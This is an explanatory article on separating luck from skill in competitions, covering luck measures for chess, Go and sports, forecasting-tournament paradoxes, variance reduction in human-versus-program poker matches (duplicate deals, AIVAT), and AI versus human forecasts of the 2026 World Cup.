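Gilbert and Wells measured luck at 0.586 for Go, from about 42,000 professional games, and 0.640 for chess, from about 65,000 games between leading players. A player one standard deviation above the average has an expected score of 72% against an average player in Go and 66% in chess. The difference between the two luck values is several times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But Gilbert and Wells conclude that chess has more luck than Go only on the condition that the two groups of players cover a similar range of ability.

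Luck shares from different studies are seldom comparable, because each study defines them differently. This measure gives 0.90 for baseball. Another measure in the same paper, based on how much it helps to know which team is playing, gives 0.99. Luck's share of the 2026 table was 34%. There is no contradiction here: a single baseball game is nearly all luck, and 162 of them are mostly skill. (The 0.90 is also less certain than it looks, as a second way of fitting the same model gives 0.95.)

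Jerdee and Newman, in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, give the probability that a player with a skill lead of s wins as

α/2 + (1 − α)/(1 + e^(−βs))

With probability α, a coin flip decides the game. Otherwise the Bradley-Terry model applies, and β sets how much a given lead in skill raises the better player's chance of winning. Jerdee and Newman call β the depth of competition. It is the number of skill levels between a typical pair of players. A player one level above another wins 73% of the time if there are no coin flips. Robertie, who judged BKG's strength against world-class players, had proposed nearly the same unit in 1980, but he counted the levels between the best player and the worst. That count tends to grow with the number of players.

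| Competition | Depth (β) | Luck (α) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Men's international football | 1.73 | 0.04 |

The luck column is weak evidence because coin flips and shallow competition produce much the same results when most games are fairly even. The model can detect luck when the hierarchy is steep, as in dominance fights among captive mice, where α was about 0.25.

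Skill can also be measured by how much players improve. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking for Popular Card & Board Games* (Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues, 2024) looked at how win rates grow with experience. It ranked chess highest for skill and the betting game teen patti lowest, with rummy and ludo in between. The order is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. The sample for classical chess came from a tournament with only 14 places, and none of the factors tested was significant in it. Much of the data on the other three games came from a gaming company, and the industry has a lot of money at stake in whether the law treats such games as skill or chance.

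### What happens when an AI joins

International football is deeper than chess in Jerdee and Newman's table, probably because of the choice of competitors rather than because football takes more skill. National teams range from world champions to part-timers, while the chess sample contained only regular players on one website. (Jerdee and Newman also removed all draws.) The share of luck therefore depends on the group of players as well as the game, and even a very demanding game is decided mostly by luck when the players are nearly equal in skill.

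*Luck is Hard to Beat* (2017) builds a measure on this idea. The measure is the number of teams that would have to leave a league before the results of the rest looked like pure luck. The paper applies it to 1,503 seasons of basketball, football, volleyball and handball.

Adding a competitor has the opposite effect, which matters when an AI enters a human contest. Suppose 20 equally good players meet in a league. Their final table is 100% luck. Now an AI joins that beats each of them 90% of the time, and everyone plays everyone else five times, for 100 games each. The AI can expect 90 wins, and each person can expect 95 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 48. The skill variance is

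(20 × 2² + 40²)/21 = 80

The luck variance is about 25, so the luck share has fallen from 100% to about 24%, but the order of the 20 people is still entirely due to luck.

This can make shrinkage misleading. The luckiest person in this league would typically win about 57 games. Shrinking that score with a reliability of 76% gives an estimate of about 55, although the player's true level is 48. The reliability is high only because of the AI, so it doesn't measure differences between the people. It is better to calculate reliability separately for the group being compared. The same problem can arise when one person enters a table full of AI systems of similar strength.

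### Why the leader of a long table is lucky

The more entrants a table has, the luckier its leader is likely to be. Suppose 100 entrants are equally skilled and their scores follow a normal distribution. The probability that all of them score less than z standard deviations above the average is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(z) is the probability for one entrant. This reaches 50% at z = 2.46, so the leader's median score is 2.46 standard deviations above the average. The leader's mean score is slightly higher, at 2.51, because the distribution of leading scores has a longer tail on the high side.

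| Equal entrants | Leader's average lead over the mean |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 300 | 2.9 |

If 100 equal programs each play 100 games against an equally strong opponent, the standard deviation of each program's score is 5 wins, and the best of them will win about 62 or 63. A program chosen before the games has only a 0.6% chance of winning 63 or more (the one-sided p-value), but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ = 45%. That p-value therefore overstates the evidence that the leader is stronger than its opponent, because the leader was chosen after the games.

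When entrants differ in skill, the leader is usually both good and lucky. If wins were normally distributed with the spread of the 2026 baseball table, the best of 30 teams would typically finish about 2.04 × 10.8 = 22 wins above the average, as the Brewers did. By the shrinkage estimate, 7.6 of those wins were luck. If its assumptions hold, that estimate already allows for our having picked the Brewers because they finished first. Even in a league of 30 equal teams, the leader would typically win 94 games.

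Forecasting contests have the same problem, often with smaller margins. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a tournament in the mathematics department at York, where colleagues gave probabilities for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002 in average Brier score over a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds.

MacKay shows that if two forecasts typically differ by δ, the difference between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. For forecasts 10 percentage points apart over 100 questions, this is at most 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so a convincing margin is about 0.02. The margin MacKay examined was a tenth of that, and he concludes that the winner "had probably got lucky". He estimates that the top 15 to 20 forecasters could be ranked only to within three to five places either way. The same caution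 applies to tables of AI and human forecasts for the 2026 World Cup.

### The prediction tournament paradox

In most sports, the best competitor is the most likely to win. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found that this is not always true in forecasting tournaments.

Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 yes-or-no questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each contestant had a typical error, σ. When the true probability was p, the contestant forecast either p + σ or p − σ with equal probability, except that forecasts below 0% became 0% and those above 100% became 100%. Errors were independent across questions and contestants. The score was the sum of the Brier scores on all the questions. Someone who always knew the true probabilities would average 16.75, because the events themselves are uncertain. An error of σ on every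 question adds about 100σ² to that.

In a head-to-head contest, a contestant with an error of 10 points beats one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time.

Aldous then simulated 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

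To see why in a simpler case, suppose the true probability is 50% on all 100 questions. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25 × 100 = 25. Another contestant says 40% or 60% at random. Each question adds 0.4² = 0.16 to that contestant's score if the forecast is on the right side of 50% and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is on the wrong side. The total averages 26, with a standard deviation of 1. To beat the perfect forecaster, this contestant has to be on the right side on at least 56 questions, which happens 14% of the time.

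A less accurate contestant is unlikely to beat a perfect forecaster, but there is a good chance that someone in a crowd of them will. The most accurate contestants make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so they are like a single entrant. The less accurate ones all differ, so each has a separate chance of being lucky. A contestant with 10-point errors scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so three standard deviations of luck would bring the score down to 23. With 20-point errors, the average is 29 and the standard deviation is 2, so the same luck would also give 23. In a field of 300, somebody will probably be about that lucky, and the perfect forecaster will still have 25.

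Forecasting differs from most sports, where mistakes nearly always hurt the result. A basketball player who aims badly rarely scores more because of it. But a forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% scores better because of the error about as often as they score worse, and the average penalty is only the square of the error, 0.01 per question.

The paradox weakens when nobody is very accurate. Aldous repeated the simulation with errors from 5 to 35 points, then 10 to 40 and 15 to 45. The best forecasters soon became the most likely winners, though wins were still spread more widely than one might expect. Drawing the errors from a continuous range instead of exactly plus or minus σ made the effect stronger. In another version, half the contestants always guessed too high and half too low. When the events happened about as often as expected, a contestant near the top in accuracy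 usually won, but when they didn't, some of the biased contestants came out ahead.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real tournaments. Aldous considers the most serious weakness to be the assumption that forecasters' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so 300 of them don't produce 300 independent sets of forecasts. AI systems trained on similar text may be even more alike. Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so it is also hard to check whether the best forecasters are accurate enough for the paradox to arise. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) notes that a model can roughly estimate the leaders' accuracy from the spread of the scores, but that the model's assumptions are "not readily verifiable".

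The extreme result, where the best forecasters never win, is therefore probably rare. The milder result, that first place among hundreds of entrants on 100 questions is weak evidence of being the best, is more robust. MacKay's calculations suggest that luck matters less with more questions. A forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, but only a 2% chance over 400.

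### Several entries and unannounced losses

A developer can take advantage of all this by entering more than once. Suppose the questions are again all 50–50, and a developer enters ten programs that each say 40% or 60% at random. Each has a 14% chance of beating a perfect forecaster. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.864¹⁰ = 77%

With 20 entries, it is 95%. All of these programs are worse than the perfect forecaster, and the developer has learned nothing about which one to use next time.

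Variants of one system are more alike than independent entries, which reduces the advantage of entering several. If the luck of any two entries has a correlation of r, the best entry's average gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − r). The best of ten independent entries gains 1.54 standard deviations on average, but with a correlation of 0.75 it gains half that, 0.77. This is still a substantial head start when the leaders are close together, and a developer gets the same advantage by testing the variants in private and entering only the best.

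Prizes for first place increase the role of luck. MacKay points out that contestants slightly behind near the end have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts, because an honest forecast would probably leave them second. While leading in 2010, MacKay switched to cautious probabilities that turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers'. The runner-up was also using the bookmakers' probabilities, so MacKay's lead was safe.

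Publicizing wins and keeping quiet about losses has the same effect as entering many times. Equal players have a 19% chance of a given side winning at least four games out of five. If a developer arranges ten such matches and announces only the best result, the chance of having at least one win like that to announce is

1 − 0.8125¹⁰ = 87%

A program that wins 80% of its games would almost certainly have a win by 4–1 or better among its matches, but an equal program would have one with probability 0.87. The announcement is therefore only 1/0.87 = 1.15 times as likely from the stronger program. If the developer had played just one match and promised to publish the result, a win by 4–1 or better would be 0.737/0.1875 = 3.9 times as likely from the stronger program, even if the games were identical to those in the announced match.

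This doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. If ten developers each play one match and publish the result, but newspapers cover only the wins, their readers see the same selection. To interpret a win, readers need to know how many other matches would have made the news if they had gone well.

### Do repeated high finishes answer the objection?

The natural reply is that luck doesn't last. An entrant who finishes near the top again and again must be good.

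Once the first tournament has singled out an entrant, the second is a fresh test with no selection effect. Among 100 equal entrants, last year's winner has only a 10% chance of finishing in the top ten this year. If a strong entrant would do so 60% of the time, one such finish has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of skill, and two have a combined ratio of 36.

But this works only if somebody names the entrant before the second tournament. If the same 100 equal entrants play in two tournaments, on average 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 of them will make the top ten both times. Over five tournaments, about eight will make it at least twice. An article written afterward about one of those eight could describe a consistent record that was entirely luck.

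The best-known evidence for lasting skill comes from the "superforecasters", the top performers in a series of tournaments on forecasting world events. Each year the organizers picked them out and put them into elite teams. According to a paper that Aldous quotes, they "maintained high accuracy across hundreds of questions" for two years, without the expected fall toward the average. This is much better evidence than a single win, because hundreds of questions are enough for real differences to show and the organizers had selected these people beforehand. The cause is less clear, since working with other strong forecasters may have improved their forecasts and hidden a fall that would otherwise have happened. Aldous makes the related point that the case for training is stronger if high scores are a poor guide to ability.

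MacKay won in 2010 but did much worse in later tournaments, which he puts down to colleagues starting to use official ratings data. That may be true, but his results would also have declined if his win had been lucky.

Repeating a contest also fails to separate luck from skill when the same luck affects both results. If two tournaments ask about related events, and fewer of them happen than expected, an entrant who always guesses low will do well in both through the same luck. A new version of an AI may also compete under the old name, as AlphaGo's did, so two high finishes may belong to different programs.

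Counting first places favors entrants whose scores vary a lot, and the most accurate forecasters' scores vary the least. Running more tournaments doesn't fix this. In Aldous's first simulation, the contestant most likely to win a tournament was around 100th in accuracy, and that contestant is also the most likely to win two or three.

Adding up the scores avoids this. In the example where every true probability is 50%, the contestant who says 40% or 60% at random beats the perfect forecaster in 14% of 100-question tournaments. Over ten tournaments, this contestant would probably finish ahead at least once. But the chance of finishing ahead on the total score for all 1,000 questions is less than 0.1%.

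## Removing luck from the score

Playing more games reduces the share of luck in the score, but it takes more of people's time. In January 2017, four poker professionals took 20 days to play 120,000 hands against a program called Libratus (Brown, 2018). Estimating the luck in each game and subtracting it from the score is often quicker.

Poker researchers have the most practice at removing luck from the score. Their usual test is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and between stages the players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. According to *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on the program of that name, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals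 consider a 50 mbb edge sizable.

In the Libratus match, one hand had a standard deviation of about 14,000 mbb, 280 times that edge. Detecting a 50 mbb edge with 80% power would therefore take

((1.96 + 0.84) × 14,000/50)² ≈ 615,000 hands

At the pace of the Libratus match, that is more than 100 days of play.

### Duplicate deals

In duplicate play, two people play the program at separate tables, and the cards that go to the person at one table go to the program at the other. Good cards then help the people at one table and the program at the other, so most of the luck cancels when the two results are added. (Scoring two forecasters on the same questions works in a similar way.)

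In 2007 the program Polaris played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami like this at limit hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* gives the results over 3,990 hands: Laak won $2,670 and Eslami lost $2,275. Let s be the average result of the two men and L the luck in Laak's cards:

s + L = 2,670

s − L = −2,275

So s is $197.50 and L is about $2,470, more than 12 times as much. Somebody who watched only one table would have seen a clear winner, but a different one at each table. Together the two men finished $395 ahead, about 10 cents a hand, and the university found no significant difference in skill. (L also includes any difference in skill between Laak and Eslami.)

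Duplicate play doesn't require anybody to estimate what a hand is worth, so there is little to dispute. But it needs two people, since one person might remember the cards. It also leaves some luck in the score. If Laak folds a hand that the program plays to the end at the other table, the later cards affect only one of the two results.

### All-in pots

Once both players have bet all their chips, they have no decisions left, so the result depends only on the remaining cards. Suppose each player has put in 100 chips and the program has an 80% chance of winning the pot. It will gain or lose 100 chips, but its expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Recording 60 instead of the actual result leaves the long-run average unchanged and removes random variation with a standard deviation of 80 chips.

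Scoring a hand by the expected value of the pot corrects only for the luck of the cards that come after the last bet. A player dealt a pair of kings against a pair of aces was already unlucky before then, and that bad luck still lowers his score.

### A game with two cards

Control variates extend the idea to chance events that come before further decisions. They need an estimate of how much each event helped. Take a deck with one high card and one low card. The program gets one of them at random, the players bet, and four outcomes are equally likely:

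| Program's card | Result | Estimated luck | Corrected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | +12 | +6 | +6 |
| High | +4 | +6 | −2 |
| Low | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Low | −10 | −6 | −4 |

The values in the luck column are guesses made before the game. The program gets each card half the time, so the corrections average zero, and the average result is +1 with or without them. But because the high card usually comes with a good result, the corrections reduce the standard deviation from 8.1 to 4.1. This makes the average as precise as it would be with nearly four times as many uncorrected games.

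A bad guess makes the score noisier but doesn't favor either side. The high card is really worth 7 chips more than the average and the low card 7 less, but using 7 instead of 6 would only lower the standard deviation to 4.0. Swapping the two values (−6 for high and +6 for low) would raise it to 13.6, but the average would still be +1.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general formula:

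corrected result = v − c(w − ω)

Here v is the result, w is the estimate, ω is the long-run average of w, and c is a constant. The best choice of c leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between v and w. In the card game ρ is 0.87, so about a quarter of the variance remains.

The scorer has to guess what each card is worth before seeing the data. Suppose the program gets the high card in six hands out of ten, and the scorer then decides that the high card is worth −100 and the low card +100. The correction adds 6 × 100 − 4 × 100 = 200 chips to the program's score, or 20 per hand, regardless of how well it played.

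### AIVAT

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), short for action-informed value assessment tool, corrects for the program's own random choices as well as for the cards. Good poker players have to randomize, for example by bluffing only some of the time, and a given choice can be lucky or unlucky. AIVAT needs a full record of the hands, a value function that estimates what each position is worth, and the strategy of at least one player. The strategy must include the probability of every action with every hand that player could hold. These probabilities are available for many programs but not for people.

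Suppose a program calls a bet 60% of the time and folds 40% of the time, and the value function gives calling a value of −20 chips and folding −5. The average is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−5) = −14. If the program calls, it has done 6 chips worse than average, so AIVAT adds 6 to its score. If it folds, AIVAT subtracts 9. The average correction is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 9 = 0, and it would be zero whatever the two values were. Burch and colleagues prove that every correction AIVAT makes averages zero, so players can't improve their expected score by adapting to the method.

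Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, publish the separate steps for language models that each played 5,000 hands against a specialist program, GTO Wizard AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 won 290.5 mbb per hand in chips. The known strategy here was the specialist's, and AIVAT made three adjustments:

- It replaced the specialist's actual cards with all the cards it could have held while playing the same way, weighted by their probability. GPT-5.4 couldn't see those cards, so it would have acted the same against any of them. This lowered its result to 55.2.
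- It subtracted 95.9 for luck in the deal.
- It subtracted 137.7 for luck in the specialist's random choices.

That leaves 55.2 − 95.9 − 137.7 = −178.4 mbb. GPT-5.4 won chips, but would have lost heavily in the long run.

How much AIVAT helps depends on how accurate its value function is. Burch and colleagues had a weak program play itself for a million hands of no-limit hold'em. An older method called MIVAT, which corrects only for the cards, cut the standard deviation by 18%. AIVAT cut it by 69%, and counting chips would take about ten times as many hands to reach the same precision. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny game made for research, the value function was almost exact and AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the value function was less accurate and AIVAT cut it by 48% to 75%. The true average in that test was 0.694 chips per game.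 After 100,000 games, counting chips gave 0.717, while AIVAT with the stronger player's strategy gave 0.691.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that AIVAT worked even better with DeepStack, where the reported cut was 85%. Detecting a 50 mbb edge requires 615,000 hands without AIVAT, about 60,000 with a 69% cut, and about 14,000 with an 85% cut.

### Four poker matches

The table gives each program's margin over its human opponents. The standard errors for Claudico and Libratus are estimates, because the main published results of those matches don't include them.

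| Match | Hands | Margin (mbb) | Standard error | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claudico, 2015, chips | 80,000 | −92 | about 49 | 0.06 |
| DeepStack, 2016, chips | 44,852 | +492 | 112 | 0.00001 |
| DeepStack, 2016, AIVAT | 44,852 | +486 | 20 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Libratus, 2017, chips | 120,000 | +147 | about 40 | 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, 2019, chips | 10,000 | −70 | 88 | 0.43 |
| Pluribus, 2019, AIVAT | 10,000 | +48 | 25 | 0.055 |

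Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost $732,713 in play money to four professionals over 80,000 hands. With a big blind of $100, that is about 0.092 big blinds per hand, or 92 mbb. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie". Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World’s Top Bot* reports that the researchers didn't think the result proved Claudico inferior, given poker's variance, the number of hands and the margin.

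If hands varied as much as in the Libratus match, the standard error was 14,000/√80,000 = 49 mbb. Claudico's loss was then 1.85 standard errors, which fits Burch and colleagues' description of the result as "on the edge of statistical significance". The 95% interval runs from a win of 5 mbb to a loss of 189. (This estimate is rough, because the variance depends on how people play. DeepStack's opponents produced a standard deviation of about 24,000 mbb, which would make the loss only 1.1 standard errors.)

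The word "tie" is misleading, though, because a result that narrowly misses significance is still evidence against equality. On the 49 mbb estimate, the likelihood ratio in favor of a 92 mbb gap over no gap is e^(1.85²/2) = 5.5. The interval also includes losses several times larger than professionals consider sizable. But the result is stronger evidence about the team than about each player. Bjorn Li won $529,033, or 72% of the total, while Jason Les lost $80,482, according to The Robot Report.

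DeepStack's developers asked 33 professionals to play 3,000 hands each, and eleven finished. Three of the eleven ended ahead in chips, but AIVAT estimated that all eleven would lose in the long run, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The exception, Martin Sturc, had won 515 mbb per hand. AIVAT estimated his long-run loss at 70, plus or minus 119 at 95% confidence, so he may have been the better player. Over all 33 players, AIVAT barely changed the margin but made its interval 5.5 times narrower, as if the match had been 30 times as long. AIVAT can't correct for the choice of opponents, and Brown notes that these professionals didn't specialize in the two-player game.

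Libratus did play specialists. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that it won $1,766,250 in play money over 120,000 hands, which is 147 mbb per hand at $100 per big blind. Brown gives a p-value of 0.0002. If that is two-sided, the win is 3.72 standard errors above zero, so one standard error is 147/3.72, or about 40 mbb per hand. Multiplying by √120,000 gives the standard deviation of 14,000 used above.

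The p-value treats hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match. Libratus, for example, computed responses overnight to bet sizes its opponents had used. The win is still strong evidence of skill, even without AIVAT, because the p-value would exceed 5% only if the 120,000 hands carried no more information than about 33,000 independent ones.

### Recomputing Pluribus

Pluribus played six-player hold'em against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It lost chips. After applying AIVAT, Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report a win of 48 mbb per hand with a standard error of 25 and a p-value of 0.028. The calculation is easy to repeat:

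48/25 = 1.92 standard errors

one-sided p-value = 0.027

two-sided p-value = 0.055

95% interval = 48 ± 1.96 × 25, or −1 to +97

The small difference from 0.028 is due to rounding. The published test is one-sided, so it checks only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents. In a two-sided test, the result is just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

Tuomas Sandholm had also directed the development of Claudico. Claudico lost by 1.85 standard errors, by the estimate above, and the university called the match a tie. Pluribus won by 1.92 standard errors, and the paper describes it as stronger than top professionals. Taken alone, Claudico's result is about as strong evidence that it was weaker than its opponents as Pluribus's result is that it was stronger than its own.

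In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won by an average of 32 mbb with a standard error of 15, so its lead was 2.13 standard errors. Combining the two experiments gives a z-score of (1.92 + 2.13)/√2 = 2.86, or a two-sided p-value of 0.004. This is good evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals as a group, although its lead over Ferguson alone was not significant.

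Other researchers can't fully check the correction because Pluribus's action probabilities aren't public. Kim and Sandholm tried to correct for the cards alone and got −98 mbb (standard error 85) with one method and −22 mbb (standard error 75) with another. Both estimates are compatible with +48, but neither would have shown a win.

Kim and Sandholm also used the Pluribus records to show the effect of choosing the value function after the match. By tuning it to minimize the variance, they made all 14 players appear to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other tunings, they could "prove" that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost. They stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct and that they know of no published AIVAT result in which the value function was chosen afterward. Readers of a luck-adjusted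 score should still check that the value function was fixed before the match.

### Judging the moves

In backgammon, a program can estimate the luck in each roll by comparing the player's expected result after it with the average over all 36 possible rolls. If the expected result is +0.1 points before the roll and +0.7 after a double six, the luck is +0.6. Subtracting the total luck from the final score is another use of control variates, so it leaves the average score unchanged even when the program's estimates are imperfect.

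A strong program can judge play in chess or backgammon by comparing each move with the best one it can find and adding up the differences in value. This gives dozens of measurements per game instead of one result, and it can show that the loser played better, as Berliner concluded Villa had when he lost to BKG.

But scoring moves this way depends on the judge being right. If the judge misjudges a type of position, it will count good moves as errors every time, and playing more games won't correct this. A copy of the judge would make no errors by this measure even if it lost every game, and a person who found a better move than the judge would lose marks for it. This matters little when a far stronger chess program judges two people, but a lot when one competitor is an AI about as strong as the judge, especially if it learned from the judge or was trained in the same way.

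The University of Alberta says that Polaris may have made better decisions than Laak and Eslami, despite finishing behind. This analysis is weaker evidence than the duplicate score because it came from the program's own developers. It would be more convincing if it used an independently developed judge, played out the disputed positions many times, and checked that players who make fewer errors go on to win more.

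Even a perfect judge can miss weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, somebody who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, so none of those choices counts as a mistake. But an opponent who notices the pattern will win every time. *DeepStack* describes two poker programs that were within 20 mbb of each other head to head, although a method for finding weaknesses could win 1,300 mbb more per hand from one than from the other.

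### Language models at the table

Three recent poker tests of language models had no human players. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament of nine models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists its final bankroll as $136,691, against $133,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, after 3,799 hands each. If hands varied as much as they did at Pluribus's table, the difference between two such totals would have a standard error of about $15,000, five times o3's lead. In a longer test, Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played each other over 20,000 hands.

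With AIVAT, the 5,000 hands per model in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* were enough to show that the best models of early 2026 lost to the specialist program, but too few to rank the leaders. GPT-5.3 lost 160 mbb per hand and GPT-5.4 lost 178, with reported uncertainties of 30 and 37. Provost and colleagues list no human score against the same program, so the results don't show how the models compare with people.

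A match between a person and a language model would be harder to correct for luck. Nobody knows the person's action probabilities, and estimating the model's would mean asking it repeatedly how it would have played each of more than a thousand possible hands. If the match were corrected only for the cards, with the 18% cut that Burch and colleagues measured, detecting a 50 mbb edge would still take about 410,000 hands, and a 500 mbb edge about 4,100. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915, so the model's side of a 410,000-hand match would cost nearly $160,000 at the same rate.

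## AI and human forecasts of the 2026 World Cup

The 2026 men's football World Cup had 48 teams and 104 matches, and Spain won it by beating Argentina 1–0 in extra time. At least six projects had AI models forecast the tournament. Most asked for the result of each match after 90 minutes (a win for either team or a draw). The models couldn't have seen the results in training, and bookmakers' odds provide a strong benchmark for every match. But 104 matches is a small sample, and all six projects share the same matches and upsets.

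### Twelve models and 1,200 picks

The computer maker Lenovo and the video service Migu ran a contest between 12 Chinese AI models and the public. After 100 matches, the models had got 788 of their 1,200 picks right (65.7%), while the public had averaged 58.9%, according to *12个国产AI猜了100场球* (刘, 2026).

If the 1,200 picks were independent, the AI figure would have a standard error of √(0.657 × 0.343/1,200) = 1.4 percentage points. But the models mostly made the same picks. According to DoNews' *AI预测不了“佛得角”* (2026), all 12 backed Brazil to beat Morocco, and 11 of the 12 backed Spain against Cape Verde and Portugal against Congo. All three matches were draws, and they produced 36 wrong picks. Every model was wrong on 15 of the 100 matches. Independent models that each miss 34.3% of the time would all miss the same match about once in 380,000 matches.

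With k forecasters, n matches and a correlation of r between any two forecasters' results, the picks carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective picks = kn/(1 + (k − 1)r)

The spread of the forecasters' scores gives an estimate of r, because luck they all share doesn't increase the spread. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten AI assistants forecast the whole tournament before it began. The assistants got between 42 and 46 of the 72 group matches right, and six of them got exactly 42. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 1.5 matches, compared with about 4.2 expected from equally good independent forecasters. So r was about 1 − 1.5²/4.2² = 0.87. If r was the same for the Chinese models, their 1,200 picks were equivalent to about 114 independent ones, and the standard error was 4.5 points.

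China Mobile's model, Jiutian, led the table with 71 correct. If the 12 models were equal and independent, each score would have a standard deviation of 4.75, and the best of 12 would on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean:

65.7 + 1.63 × 4.75 = 73.4

Luck alone would therefore put the leader near 73, slightly above the actual leader. Correlation multiplies the expected lead by √(1 − r):

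| Correlation | Effective picks | Leader's expected score from luck alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,200 | 73.4 |
| 0.5 | 185 | 71.1 |
| 0.8 | 122 | 69.1 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 68.1 |

Correlation makes the 1,200 picks weaker evidence about AI in general, but it makes a given lead within the table stronger evidence of skill. At a correlation of 0.5, equally good models would typically produce a leader on 71 by luck alone. At 0.8, they would produce a leader on 71 or more about 10% of the time, and at 0.9 less than 1% of the time. Jiutian may therefore be better than the average of the 12. It may also have departed from the consensus more often than the others, which makes a model's score depend more on luck. The models at the top were only one to three matches apart, which is very little evidence that Jiutian was better than the runner-up.

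A model could also come first on other measures. Tencent's Hunyuan was best at naming the 32 teams that would reach the knockout stage, and Alibaba's Qwen had the longest run of correct picks, at 14. A model with a 65.7% chance of getting each pick right has an 8% chance of a run of 14 in 100 matches, but among 12 such models picking independently, the chance that at least one has a run that long is 64%.

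The models started badly. On June 13 they were at 43.8%, which fits 21 correct picks out of 48, or only four matches, while the public was at 54.4%. The article credits the models' recovery partly to the information that built up during the tournament, but the public's score rose as well. 凤凰网科技's *12大AI集体预测世界杯* (2026) puts the scores after 66 matches at 61.9% for AI and 54.6% for the public. Over the next 34 matches, the models must have scored about 73% and the public about 67%, probably because those matches were easier to predict.

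### The average fan, the best fan and the favorite

The average fan is an easy opponent. Suppose that all the models always back the favorite, that the favorite wins 66 matches out of 100, and that 85% of fans back it too. In those 66 matches the models lead the public by 15 points. In the other 34, suppose 8% of fans pick the actual result, so the public leads by 8 points. The models' average lead is

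0.66 × 15 − 0.34 × 8 = 7.2 points

This is close to the 6.8 points in the Lenovo contest, and its standard error is 1.1 points, because upsets lower the scores of both the models and the public. The lead over the average fan is therefore probably not luck, but anyone could have had the same lead by following a list of odds.

The best of millions of fans is very hard to beat. A tiler from Chongqing named 31 of the 32 teams that reached the knockout stage, while the best model named 29 and the average model 26.7. The reported odds against naming 31, 180 million to 1, are for random picks, but most fans know which teams are good. More than 25 million people took part in the contest. If a tenth of them filled in a list and each informed list had a one-in-a-million chance of 31 hits, two or three people would be expected to manage it.

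The betting market is a better standard because it forecasts well and nobody picks it out after the event. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, describes evidence that bookmakers' forecasts improved relative to those of experts as the betting industry became more competitive. The simple rule of always backing the market's favorite is enough to match most of the AI models.

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDCUP ARENA*, gave six models live web search and a file on both teams before every match. On average, the models picked the right result 63.9% of the time, while always picking the favorite would have been right 64.4% of the time. The models picked the favorite in 86% to 90% of matches. Each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, but there were 27. Claude, the best of the six, got two more matches right than always picking the favorite would have.

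A different project with almost the same name compared 13 AI systems with the bookmaker BetVictor, the prediction market Polymarket and a group of football fans. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDCUPARENA*, give the following shares of correct results:

- Claude Opus 4.7 with web search, the best AI system: 70.7%
- The fans' most common pick: 69.7%
- BetVictor: 68.3%
- Polymarket: 65.4%

The fans did far better here than in the Lenovo contest, at least partly because a group's most common pick is usually better than the average member's.

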